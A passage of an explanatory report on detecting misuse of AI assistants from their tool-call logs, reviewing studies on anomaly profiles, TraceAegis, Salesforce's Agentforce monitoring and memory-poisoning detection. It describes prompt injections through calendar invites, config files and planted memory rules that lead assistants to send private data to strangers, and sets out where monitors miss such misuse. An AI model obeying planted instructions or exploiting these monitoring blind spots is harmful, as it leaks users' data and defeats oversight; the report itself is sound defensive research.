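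This should reduce the noise, but the rule looks back only nine minutes each time it runs, so an attack spread over an afternoon could avoid it. The rule would also miss an attack that needs only one suspicious action. The same logic would probably still flag the harmless Python download, because Codex triggered two different Sophos rules within three seconds.

### Misuse that raised no alert

A study of alerts can't measure a detection rate, because it leaves out any misuse that no rule matched. Intezer's 0.02% therefore shows only that attacks through assistants are rare among the alerts, not that they are rare overall. For example, the miner on the Linux computer had been running since the machine started up, but nobody received an alert until the developer installed a security tool.

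The detection gap is probably widest for misuse that looks like office work. Fishbein points out that employees paste documents into assistants and connect them to company accounts, and that endpoint tools detect almost none of this. In *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*, Alspach (2026) quotes Corde, the security company's product chief, making a similar point about activity inside assistant platforms. Corde has a product to sell, but the point is sound for cloud assistants, because their actions leave few records on the employee's laptop.

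The three studies also concern work computers, and mostly coding assistants. They contain no evidence about a phone assistant that reads private messages or texts a stranger. To estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed, researchers would have to stage misuse and count how often it triggers an alert, or search the transcripts of sessions that triggered no alerts.

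## Why do requests in natural language make normal activity hard to define?

A profile is useful only if past activity predicts future legitimate activity. That holds for a mail program, which does the same few things repeatedly. An assistant does whatever its user asks for next, and the language model can carry out the same request in several ways, so legitimate sessions keep producing sequences that aren't in the profile. Misuse can also follow a sequence that the assistant uses every day.

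*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes an earlier form of this problem in network traffic. Researchers had built many anomaly detectors with machine learning, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson argued that one of the main reasons was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspect. This works in a "closed world" where the examples cover everything normal. Network traffic doesn't meet that condition because it varies much more than people expect, even within a single network. They also described a "semantic gap". A detector can find that an event is unusual, but the people who run the network need to know whether it's an attack.

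For an assistant, the closed world comes down to five assumptions:

- Normal activity recurs, so a long enough log contains nearly all of it.
- Normal activity is a small part of what is possible, so misuse will probably fall outside it.
- One profile describes one actor.
- Normal activity changes slowly enough for the profile to keep up.
- Rare activity is suspicious.

Forrest and colleagues chose programs such as sendmail partly because they met most of these conditions.

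### One request, several sequences

Suppose a user types "send my accountant the receipts". The assistant finds the receipts, looks up the accountant and sends a message. The detector still uses the small profile of five pairs of adjacent tool calls from three legitimate sessions. That profile includes the step from contacts to a message but not the step from files to contacts, so one of this session's two pairs is unseen and the session scores 50%. Any threshold below 50% would flag the session, even though the assistant did what the user wanted.

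The score also depends on things the user doesn't choose:

| What happens | Tool calls | Unseen pairs | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The assistant finds the receipts first | `read_files`, `read_contacts`, `send_message` | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| It looks up the accountant first | `read_contacts`, `read_files`, `send_message` | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| The user writes "the person I saw about my taxes", so it checks the calendar | `read_files`, `read_calendar`, `read_contacts`, `send_message` | 1 of 3 | 33% |
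| The first file search fails and it tries again | `read_files`, `read_files`, `read_contacts`, `send_message` | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| An update adds one function that finds a contact and sends a file | `read_files`, `share_file` | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The run that looks up the accountant first is the most difficult case because its tool calls are identical to those of the prompt injection that scored 100% in the earlier example. A detector given only function names can't tell the two apart. The vaguer request scores lower than the plain one only because the extra step adds a familiar pair of calls.

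How often do real assistants vary like this? Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 requests and ran each request ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 traces. The models had ten simulated functions for contacts, calendars, email and similar tasks. Yagubyan compared each pair of runs by the number of edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that turn one list of function names into the other:

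similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

Turning the first run in the table into the second takes two edits, and each run has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Across Yagubyan's traces, the average similarity was 0.87, and each model produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences per ten runs. The arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", reduced the similarity of the sequences to 0.79 and the overlap of the arguments to 0.52.

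These figures probably underestimate the variety in real use. The simulated functions always returned the same output for the same input, and even the hardest requests took only about three calls on average. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave more consistently on tasks this simple.

An assistant's actions seem to vary more on longer tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one covering customer service and the other open-ended work with websites and files. The models chose similar kinds of action each time but often in a different order. This differs from Yagubyan's result, perhaps because of task length, since a session with three calls has few possible orders. A profile that recorded only which functions the assistant uses, and not their order,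 would be more stable but would lose the clues that order provides.

Some of the variety comes from chance. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, which developers can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) asked four models 200 questions that they had to research using three functions. At a temperature of 0.7, the models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. In a smaller test at zero, with five runs per question, two models took the same actions in every run of a question, while the others averaged 1.4 and 2.3 sequences. All four varied less at zero than at 0.7 on the same questions. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the variety in models' actions but doesn't always remove it, and it doesn't affect the variety in what people ask.

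Wording also affects whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction in five equivalent ways, and many of the tested models succeeded on some versions and failed on others. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote vague instructions for desktop tasks to state exactly what counted as success. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the same measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. Both studies measured success rather than tool calls, so they are indirect evidence about logs, but a failed run usually differs somewhere from a successful one.

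Errors also make normal activity harder to define. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately caused faults in the models' tools, most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. That is good for users, but an assistant generally recovers by repeating a call or trying another function, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its download. An assistant that is better at getting around obstacles will therefore have more of these extra calls in its log.

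### How much normal activity is still missing?

Sendmail's activity soon stopped producing new combinations. An operator can check whether an assistant's log has reached a similar point with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way of estimating how much of a population a sample has missed:

chance that the next pair is new ≈ pairs seen exactly once / all pairs recorded

The three training sessions contain seven pairs, of which three occurred only once, so the estimate is 3/7, or 43%. Seven pairs are far too few for a reliable figure, and pairs from the same session aren't independent. But if many pairs have occurred only once, the operator can tell that the profile isn't ready without knowing what is missing.

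For a large service, the chance that a legitimate session contains an unseen pair has to be extremely small. A detector that flagged every session with such a pair could meet the earlier target of about 9 false alarms in a million only if no more than about 9 legitimate sessions in a million contained one.

A general assistant can do many things it has not done before. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, and the models used between 173 and 227 distinct functions. Even 173 functions allow 29,929 ordered pairs. A person with 50 sessions a day and five calls in each would generate 200 pairs of consecutive calls a day, so recording every pair once would take about 150 days even if none repeated. Most of the pairs will never occur, but a profile of past activity cannot be used to distinguish a pair that makes no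 sense from one that nobody has needed yet.

Even if normal activity is a small part of what is possible, plenty of misuse would fit a complete profile of it. An attack on a program like sendmail tends to require unusual system calls, because the program was not written to do what the attacker wants. But an assistant already has functions for reading private material and sending messages, and users routinely ask for both.

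### Whose behaviour does the profile describe?

A profile of an employee's account describes one person's habits, unless people share the password. But an assistant's log reflects the user's requests, the model's choices, the extensions the assistant has installed and sometimes the text it has just read. Changing either the user or the model would change the log.

Even one person may need more than one profile of normal activity. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in its customers' logs, warns that using one account for both administration and everyday work makes anomaly detection noisier. An AI assistant might prepare invoices in the morning, plan a child's birthday party in the evening, and check prices overnight without a new request. Separate profiles for scheduled tasks and direct requests would remove some of the noise, if the log records which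 is which.

The user's own history is a poor guide to what is normal for an assistant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, points out that an assistant may open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. Some assistants also run too briefly to establish a normal pattern. One software company's security chief cited AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine as an example of how hard short-lived assistants are to audit. A security team might see the network traffic without knowing which assistant caused it.

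### Drift after an update

A developer can replace an assistant's model overnight, and every profile of normal activity built on the old model may then be wrong. People's habits also change, but usually over weeks.

Mehta's results give some idea of how large the change could be. Four models worked on the same 50 programming tasks with the same surrounding software. GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average, Llama 3.1 70B took 27.9, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 53.3 and Gemini 3 Pro took 81.8. GPT-5's step counts had a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean, or 3.2 steps. A profile based on GPT-5 would therefore give an average Gemini session this deviation score:

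*z* = (81.8 − 10.5) / 3.2 ≈ 22

With the usual threshold of 3, almost every session after the switch would raise an alert. An ordinary update should have a smaller effect, because Mehta compared models from different companies rather than two versions of one model. A profile of someone's varied tasks would also have a larger standard deviation. None of these studies compared an assistant's logs from before and after a real update, though a company that already has the logs could do so fairly easily.

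Extension updates cause a different kind of drift. If a developer renames a function, the detector treats every pair that includes it as new, even though the assistant may be doing exactly what it did before. The operator can fix this by treating the old and new names as equivalent, but only after learning about the change.

A profile that updates continuously will adapt to slow changes, including slow misuse. A malicious extension could copy a few more files each week without departing much from recent activity. The alternative is to restart the profile after a known change, as Salesforce recommends when an employee's role changes. This works better if every session's log includes the model and extension versions. However, the detector then has no history until it has collected enough new sessions.

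Comparing users can help explain a sudden change. If thousands of assistants start behaving differently on the day a company releases a new model, the release is the likely cause. The same reasoning fails for extensions, because a malicious update would also affect all of an extension's users on the same day.

### Ordinary misuse and unusual requests

Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell Ana they'll be late. The assistant reads the calendar, finds a hidden instruction in an invitation, and follows it by reading the contacts and sending the month's appointments to a stranger. Its calls are `read_calendar`, `read_contacts` and `send_message`. Both pairs of consecutive calls are in the profile, so the session scores 0%.

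| | Receipts | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Send the accountant the receipts | Tell Ana about being late |
| Score | 50% | 0% |
| Recipient | The accountant, a saved contact | A number that isn't in the contacts |
| Content | Receipts | A month of appointments |
| Did the user authorise it? | Yes | No |

The legitimate session has the higher score, so any threshold that catches the misuse would also flag the receipts. Scoring by recipient would have ranked the two sessions correctly, since the receipts went to a saved contact and the other message went to an unknown number. But an unknown number isn't conclusive, because a user who has just hired an accountant may not have saved the number yet. The request is more informative, because it mentions an accountant and receipts in one session and gives no reason to send anything to anyone but Ana in the other.

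A profile of function names misses too much misuse, but adding exact arguments would make it flag too much normal activity. If the profile stored the exact recipient and text of each message, almost every message would be new. Yagubyan found an argument overlap of only 0.69 between runs even when the request and the functions' answers were identical, and much of the difference was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

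Some functions need more detail than others. Ma and colleagues predicted whether a model would complete a task by comparing its actions across repeated runs, either by name alone or by name and arguments. In a simulated household, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps, so the destination was essential. On AppWorld, which has many specific functions, names alone worked slightly better. Sending a message is like "go to" because one name covers both harmless and harmful uses. Recording only whether the recipient is a saved contact might keep most of the useful information without making every message unique.

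Some evidence suggests that unusual activity indicates trouble. In Yagubyan's study, models completed 90% of tasks correctly when their sequences were very similar across runs, and 61% when they were less similar. Task difficulty explains part of this gap, because hard tasks produce both more variety and more mistakes. When Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between variety and errors weakened for most models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An unusual sequence may therefore help identify a malfunction, but neither study included attacks, so they don't show that it helps identify deliberate misuse.

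Salesforce's guide illustrates the same difficulty with a fictional employee who normally views about 99 rows of customer data a day, with a standard deviation of 36. One day she views 4,151 rows, for a deviation score of 111. She is about to take the data to a competitor, but a newly promoted sales manager could produce the same score on the first day in the job. Salesforce acknowledges that alerts will be too ambiguous to be useful if a security team can't tell theft from a legitimate export.

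Rare but legitimate sessions are often important. People file a tax return once a year and might buy a house once or twice in a lifetime. These tasks resemble theft because they involve private documents, large payments and new recipients. Misuse can also be common. If a malicious extension copies files in every session, the copying soon becomes one of the most regular events in the log.

### New users and new functions

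On an assistant's first day the profile is empty, so every session with at least two calls scores 100%. Salesforce's charts of when users first opened each type of record show more apparent anomalies in the early months because there was less history to compare them with. Its sample program handles accounts with too few days of history separately instead of giving them a deviation score.

The number of days someone has had an assistant is a poor measure of their history with it, because they might install it in January and use it only five times by March. Pogorelec quotes a healthcare security leader who described authorised people using a system several times in three months and then staying away for six months or a year. The number of sessions would be a better measure, and the Good–Turing estimate would be better still, because it takes fewer sessions to establish what is normal for a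 person who asks for the same thing every day than for one who always asks for something new.

An operator could start new users with a profile built from other people's sessions. This would prevent many false alarms, but the detector would then accept any sequence that was normal for somebody. If some users regularly email files to new customers, it would also accept this from a user who never does it. The developer could also build a profile before launch by running hundreds of typical requests, as Forrest and colleagues did with artificial emails, but it would cover only the requests the developer thought of.

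Waiting for the user's own history leaves a gap in the first weeks, just when people are connecting their accounts and trying out extensions. If they install a malicious extension on the first day, its activity becomes part of the profile. Signatures and confirmation prompts matter most in this period because they don't depend on a history. A smaller gap opens whenever an established user connects a new app, since the profile has no record of the app's functions.

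### Assistants that do one job

So far, this section has covered assistants that accept almost any request. An assistant that only issues refunds or books meeting rooms may be more regular than a person. Its activity doesn't vary with boredom or changing working hours, and its developer can list the functions it needs. Salesforce describes accounts that connect one program to another as steadily and predictably active around the clock, whereas its ordinary users are active in business hours and rarely at weekends.

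Benchmark results also suggest that normal activity is easier to define when tasks are narrow. Ma and colleagues note that tasks in a simulated online shop follow a fixed pattern in which the model searches, opens a product, chooses options and buys. In Yagubyan's study, scheduling requests had the most regular sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep a detector's scope narrow and to understand the activity it covers.

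Yagubyan proposes a simple detector for such assistants. The operator runs each type of task several times to obtain a reference sequence of calls, then compares the first two calls of every real session with it. This would take few resources, and 60% of the differences between runs first appeared within two calls. But Yagubyan designed the check to find unreliable runs rather than misuse. A prompt injection can take effect only after the assistant has read the planted text, which may happen long after the first two calls. In the calendar example, all three calls match the reference.

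Regular behaviour isn't necessarily correct. In the simulated shop, even failed attempts often followed the usual steps. If a web page tricked a shopping assistant into buying the wrong product, the log would contain the normal sequence with a different item. The assistant's profile therefore needs to include a few arguments, such as the shop and the price, as well as the sequence of steps. These arguments are easier to choose when the assistant has a narrow job.

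A general assistant could have a separate profile for each type of task. This would help with frequent tasks such as arranging meetings, and planning a birthday party would not distort the profile for invoices. But each profile would have much less data. If a person's 50 daily sessions were spread evenly over 100 types of task, each type would occur once every two days, and in practice many would occur once a year. The detector would also have to decide which profile to use, and a request like "find a time for dinner with Sam, book somewhere and send him the photos from Lisbon" combines at least three tasks. If the detector chose the profile from the tool calls alone, it could mistake the theft of a calendar for an ordinary message about being late and find nothing wrong.

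In a survey from November 2026, security professionals disagreed sharply about how effective their organisations were at establishing and maintaining baselines (profiles) for AI agents. According to Pogorelec, nearly half said "not at all effective", while about two in five said very or extremely effective. Respondents may have had different assistants in mind, since a team with one narrow assistant for refunds has a much easier job than a team whose employees all use general ones. Some of the "not at all effective" answers may also have come from teams that hadn't tried, since only about half of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents at all, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins.

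The survey's sponsor, Abnormal AI, sells security products that look for unusual behaviour, and in its *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) it calls itself "the leader in behavioral AI security". It stands to gain from the survey's finding that 43% of respondents expected AI agents to be their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. More importantly, the respondents rated their own organisations. The two in five who were confident may have good profiles, or their detectors may raise few alerts because the misuse looks normal.

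## Can misuse be detected from the assistant's actions alone?

The assistant's actions alone can be enough to detect misuse when the assistant does one job in a fixed order, or when an attack causes unusual activity in the operating system. But misuse of a general assistant often leaves the same record as a legitimate request, and in those cases the actions alone are not enough to tell them apart.

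A detector may leave out the user's request for practical reasons. A company that runs assistants for other businesses may have no right to read what their customers write, and a gateway that passes tool calls to outside services may never receive the request. A detector that uses only counts and function names also can't be misled by instructions that an attacker has planted in the text.

### Learning the steps of a fixed workflow

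*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for logs from such a gateway. It uses the order of the tool calls and each call's function name, input and output. A profile of adjacent pairs of calls raises a false alarm when an assistant does familiar things in a new order. TraceAegis tries to avoid this by learning which steps have a fixed order and which can be swapped.

The main example is a clinic's assistant, which reads a patient's symptoms, suggests departments and collects a checklist from each. It always looks up symptom keywords first and then analyses the description. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the assistant may contact either one first. TraceAegis builds a profile from past normal traces in four steps:

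1. It assigns each function a level, starting from the earliest position at which the function occurs in any trace. The keyword search is on level 1 and the analysis on level 2. Orthopaedics and psychiatry occur in both orders, so they share level 3.
2. It splits each trace into chains that run down the levels. "Keywords, analysis, orthopaedics, psychiatry" becomes "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics" and "keywords, analysis, psychiatry". A trace with the departments in the opposite order gives the same two chains.
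3. It turns each chain into a rule with a condition and an action, such as "knee pain: refer to orthopaedics".
4. A language model merges the rules from chains with the same functions. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts either symptom.

TraceAegis splits a new trace in the same way. If any of its chains is missing from the profile, TraceAegis flags the trace. Otherwise it checks whether the recorded values meet the conditions of the matching rules. If the assistant sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace would pass the first check, because traces for other patients contain the same steps, but fail the second.

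The second check benefits because the clinic's assistant passes the patient's symptoms to its first function. The log therefore contains the most important part of the request, even though TraceAegis never reads the request itself. An assistant asked to text Ana might pass only her name to the contact search, and the log would not show what the message was supposed to be about.

### Results on two workflows

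Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic's assistant and on one that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. The purchasing assistant finds the item's category, works out the budget band and the buying procedure, and submits the request. Normal sessions averaged 4.7 tool calls at the clinic and 9.0 in purchasing.

The study generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each assistant. Half of the abnormal traces contained a malicious sequence that never occurred in the normal ones. The other half followed a sequence found in normal traces, but small changes to the task or to a function's output made the steps inconsistent.

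The TraceAegis paper compared five language models working alone with the same models working inside TraceAegis. The counts below cover the two strongest models. I calculated them from the published rates, which are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces.

| Workflow and model | Abnormal flagged, model alone | Abnormal flagged, with TraceAegis | Normal flagged, model alone | Normal flagged, with TraceAegis |
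|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 233 | 289 | 15 | 10 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 233 | 291 | 6 | 23 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 147 | 280 | 7 | 18 |

TraceAegis found many more of the abnormal traces, especially in purchasing, where GPT-OSS alone missed half. It also raised more false alarms in three of the four comparisons. Its false-alarm rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.7%.

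DeepSeek's precision at the clinic was 97%, but only because half the test traces were abnormal. In a service with a million sessions a day, 10 of them misuse, the same detector would raise about 33,000 false alarms daily and have a precision of 0.03%. The detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* give a quick way to compare detectors whatever the base rate:

odds of misuse after an alert = odds before the alert × *d*/*f*

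For DeepSeek at the clinic, the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate (*d*/*f*) is 0.963/0.033, or about 29. If one session in 100,000 is misuse, the ratio must be about 100,000 for half the alerts to be real. A test with 300 normal traces is far too small to show a ratio close to that.

Liu and colleagues also switched off parts of TraceAegis to find out which mattered. Without the levels, DeepSeek's accuracy at the clinic fell from 96.5% to 70.8%, and GPT-OSS's fell from 94.7% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Without the conditions, accuracy was 90.7% for DeepSeek and 88.8% for GPT-OSS. The levels matter more partly because the conditions depend on them. In one example without levels, the merged rule mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and lost the oncology step.

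In a more realistic trial, a technology company's red team, which stages attacks to test the company's own systems, targeted an assistant that searches for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. One attack hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository, and the assistant then wrote its report before running the code to check it. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 staged sequence anomalies, or 94%. That rate applies to attacks on a very regular workflow, and it doesn't measure how many false alarms the company's ordinary work would cause.

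### Why the method doesn't extend easily to open requests

TraceAegis's levels depend on some functions always coming before others. With a general assistant, almost any function can come first in some session, because one user may start by asking it to open a file and another by asking it to send a message. Given enough sessions, most functions would probably end up on level 1, leaving TraceAegis little order to check.

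TraceAegis keeps every relationship it has found between functions, so more data can only make its profile more permissive. If the training traces include an attack, TraceAegis will keep treating that attack's sequence of functions as acceptable.

TraceAegis would have to rely mostly on its consistency check. In the earlier example, a user's request to send receipts to an accountant produced the same three function names as a prompt injection that stole a file. If the profile contains the receipts session, both sessions pass the order check, and TraceAegis would need a reliable rule about recipients to tell them apart.

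The method still suits parts of a general assistant that have fixed steps. For example, it could check that the user approved a price before the assistant paid, if the log records approvals.

### Separate profiles for the user, the assistant and the organisation

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, lets customers build assistants on a platform called Agentforce. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at the [un]prompted security conference in March, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how the company looks for misuse of these assistants. Its detector narrows about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers write.

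*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), a set of notes based on the talk's transcript, reports that Salesforce monitors 55,000 organisations and that more than 12,000 assistants are active on a given day. That works out at an average of up to 150 prompts each. Customers build these assistants for different purposes, so Salesforce can't specify in advance what each one should do.

The detector compares every session with profiles of the user, the assistant and the organisation. A session that reads 5,000 customer records may be unusual for the user but normal for an assistant that compiles monthly reports, so the assistant's profile can prevent a false alarm. The assistant's profile can also reveal a change that the user's profile would miss, such as when a finance manager who reads payment details every day has an appointment-booking assistant that suddenly reads them for the first time. Salesforce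 found that profiles of assistants produced substantially fewer false alarms than profiles of users alone, because an assistant built for one job is more predictable than a person.

The measures concern how much data a session reads and how sensitive it is:

| Measure | What a high value might indicate |
|---|---|
| Database calls in a session | Repeated collection of data |
| Share of the available data that the session reads | Copying a whole dataset instead of looking up one record |
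| Rarity of the fields that the session reads | Work outside the assistant's usual job |
| Use of fields marked as personal or sensitive | Exposure of private information |

The detector scores each measure by how many standard deviations it is from the profile, then combines the scores. A large legitimate export could be unusual for the user, the assistant and the organisation at the same time, because all three deviations are measured from the same session. This weakens the claim in the notes that three deviations at once are much less likely to occur by chance than one, which is true of independent measurements.

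In a fictional example from Salesforce's guide to its customers' logs, an employee's activity triggers four alerts, for the volume of data, the wider scope, the speed, and a type of record she had never viewed. The guide suggests merging the four into one weighted score. This saves the analyst from handling one event four times, but the four findings still largely result from one burst of browsing.

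### A measure that described the assistant's design

The Salesforce team also scored the complexity of database queries, expecting that people who steal data would write complicated ones. The score was a poor guide to misuse because the assistant writes the queries, so their complexity mostly reflected the assistant's design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better, and the team dropped the score.

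Other measures developed for monitoring people could fail in the same way. An employee's login at 3 a.m. may indicate a stolen password, but an assistant active at that hour may be running a scheduled job.

The team also chose a simple distance calculation for the detector, accepting that a more complicated method might be more accurate. A language model can turn the calculation into a plain explanation of the alert, for example, that the assistant read a sensitive field it had never used before. An investigator can then check the explanation against the log.

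New assistants need a warm-up period. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* recommends that security teams expect about 14 days of noisy alerts and warn analysts in advance, so the noise doesn't erode their trust in the detector. An assistant that receives 150 prompts a day builds up about 2,100 prompts of history in two weeks, far more than one used twice a week.

The detector runs in batches, so an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the activity, too late to stop an individual message. For immediate blocking, Salesforce's guide recommends rules for known patterns. Salesforce also plans to score sessions while they run and automatically end any session whose deviation is "statistically impossible", though a deviation score cannot give that much certainty. It intends to test this against staged attacks before offering it to customers.

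### What 30 alerts a day can and can't show

The Salesforce figures give one alert for about every 60,000 prompts. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* calls this a signal-to-noise ratio, but an alert can be false and a prompt without an alert can be misuse. The same 30 alerts are compatible with very different detectors:

| Hypothetical day | Misuse cases | Real alerts, of 30 | Precision | Detection rate |
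|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The detector finds all of a small number of cases | 10 | 10 | 33% | 100% |
| Every alert is real, but most misuse goes unnoticed | 1,000 | 30 | 100% | 3% |
| The detector finds nothing | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A program that chose 30 prompts at random would have the same ratio as Salesforce's detector. The team also tuned the detector to produce a number of alerts that analysts could handle, so that number is partly a choice. At the time of the talk, staff were still reviewing past alerts to judge which were correct.

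The ratio does put a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. Even if all 30 alerts were wrong, that would be about 17 false alarms per million prompts, which is within the range a large service needs. The ceiling is higher when counted by session, for instance 83 per million sessions if each session has five prompts. The published figures are therefore good evidence that a detector of this kind can keep the workload manageable on a very large service, but they don't measure how much misuse it finds.

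### What would carry over to a phone or laptop

Salesforce's assistants do company work such as answering customers and looking up records. They are more like the clinic assistant in TraceAegis than an assistant that can open any file on a laptop.

Detecting misuse of AI assistants also requires good logs. Salesforce's early engineering logs recorded what happened but didn't link it to a user and an assistant, so nobody could tell a busy employee from a compromised assistant.

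Separate profiles are less helpful on a personal device. If one person uses one assistant, the two profiles describe almost the same activity, and there is no organisation to provide a third. The assistant's maker could instead compare users with one another. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) outlines a related proof of concept that compares business assistants on more than 30 measures, including data access, query wording and internet addresses. It uses k-means clustering, which groups items with similar values, to find assistants that differ significantly from the rest. The measures also include scores from filters for prompt injection and toxic language, so the method doesn't rely on actions alone.

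Measuring how much data a session reads would probably detect bulk theft on a laptop, such as an extension copying a whole folder. But most people's files lack the labels that Salesforce's database has for fields holding personal data. The amount of data is also a poor guide to harm on a personal device. Muse allegedly gave a stranger one home address, which a detector looking for large volumes of data would not have flagged.

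### What system events add

A record of tool calls can miss what a program does after the assistant starts it. King and colleagues measured how much a detector gains from system events, using the 4,047 harmless and malicious sessions described earlier. For each session, they kept a record of system events and a separate application record, which contained the user's prompt, the list of available functions and the assistant's transcript.

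The assistant, Claude Code, ran in a fresh isolated container for each session. The researchers staged 17 kinds of attack. Some used tampered extensions, some used text planted in files, web pages or the assistant's memory, and some had the user ask for something harmful under a harmless pretext.

King and colleagues compared ten detectors: two that use decision trees, two models pretrained on tables of numbers, three general language models, and three smaller language models that they trained further on these sessions. Each detector worked from the system events, the application record or both. Only the results for system events show how well misuse can be detected from actions alone, because the application record includes the request.

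The study reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious session above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the harder of two tests, the researchers tested the detectors on a whole family of attacks that they had removed from the training data. With system events alone, the decision trees scored 0.733 and 0.750, the general language models 0.725 to 0.775, and the specially trained models more than 0.88. One of the specially trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.922, the best result for any detector on any record.

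Using both records was better than using the application record alone for all ten detectors. The type of attack determined which record helped more. These are averages across the ten detectors in the easier test, where the training data included every type of attack:

| Attack | Application record | System events | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Secretly writing passwords or keys to a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
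| Reading passwords or keys directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the assistant's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, a tampered extension read the secrets and wrote them to a file. System events revealed both steps, but the transcript showed neither. The planted instructions were visible in the transcript rather than in system events, because they mainly changed what the assistant wrote, and writing a misleading answer involves much the same system events as writing a good one.

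King and colleagues also tested ready-made signatures, scoring each session by how many standard rules it triggered in Falco, a free monitoring program for Linux. In the harder test, this score had an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. Falco's rules are written for servers, where starting a command shell is more suspicious than it is when a coding assistant does it.

Even the best AUROC, 0.922, is far below what a large service needs. It means that, on average, 7.8% of harmless sessions score higher than a malicious one. In a service with a million sessions a day, that is about 78,000 harmless sessions. Some malicious sessions might still score high enough to stand out, but AUROC doesn't show how many.

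The way the researchers labelled sessions may also make the detectors look more accurate than they are. They counted a session as malicious only if an automatic check found the attack's effect in the records, such as a password file being opened and data then going to a fake outside address. Attacks that left no such evidence mostly counted as negative examples. The researchers also trained the detectors on labelled attacks, so the results don't show how well a profile of normal activity would work by itself.

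A further test used 592 sessions with a different model, Devstral 2, running in different software. Most of the detectors still worked, but TabPFN, which had done well before, fell to 0.662. It relied on the number of files in the computer's temporary folder. Claude Code wrote files there in every session, but the new software wrote none in 57% of sessions. An ordinary update to an assistant could presumably cause the same failure.

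The recording method also leaves out much of what people run on their own devices. King and colleagues could attribute every event to the right session because each session had its own container. But they did not cover assistants built into code editors or desktop applications, or assistants that were already running when recording began.

### A detector that flagged ordinary email

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) found that a high test score can be almost worthless in practice. In the attack it studies, a planted document contains a rule about where to send certain emails, and the assistant saves the rule in its memory. In a later session, the assistant looks up the rule and sends an email to the attacker.

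Leong's detector used the names, order and number of tool calls, and ignored recipients and content. If the attacker's address is stored only in the memory, and the assistant can read the memory only through a logged tool call, the log of a successful attack must contain a memory lookup before the email. Leong checked 289 successful attacks of this kind and found no exceptions.

A classifier trained on 2,520 runs distinguished successful attacks from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but the runs included no ordinary sessions. They contained only 22 distinct combinations of the measures, and a simple table of those combinations did as well as the classifier. When Leong tested the classifier on combinations that were not in its training data, it did no better than always choosing the more common outcome.

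The larger problem is that the lookup-before-email pattern is also common in ordinary work. In an experiment with 13 models, it occurred in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. For example, when a user says "email my usual plumber about the leak", the assistant has to look up who the plumber is before sending the email. Leong's detector can't distinguish this session from the attack, so the two are behavioural twins, like those in Canale and Soulis's experiment.

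Even if every attack is detected at the lowest of these false-alarm rates, 0.247, *d*/*f* is only about 4. Leong calculates a precision of at most 3.85% when one session in a hundred is an attack. If one in 100,000 were an attack, precision would be about 0.004%.

Leong tried to fix the detector by having it also check the recipient. A rule that flagged email to outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test, since businesses routinely write to outsiders. A rule that required both an outside address and the memory lookup still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the paper recommended the lookup pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation.

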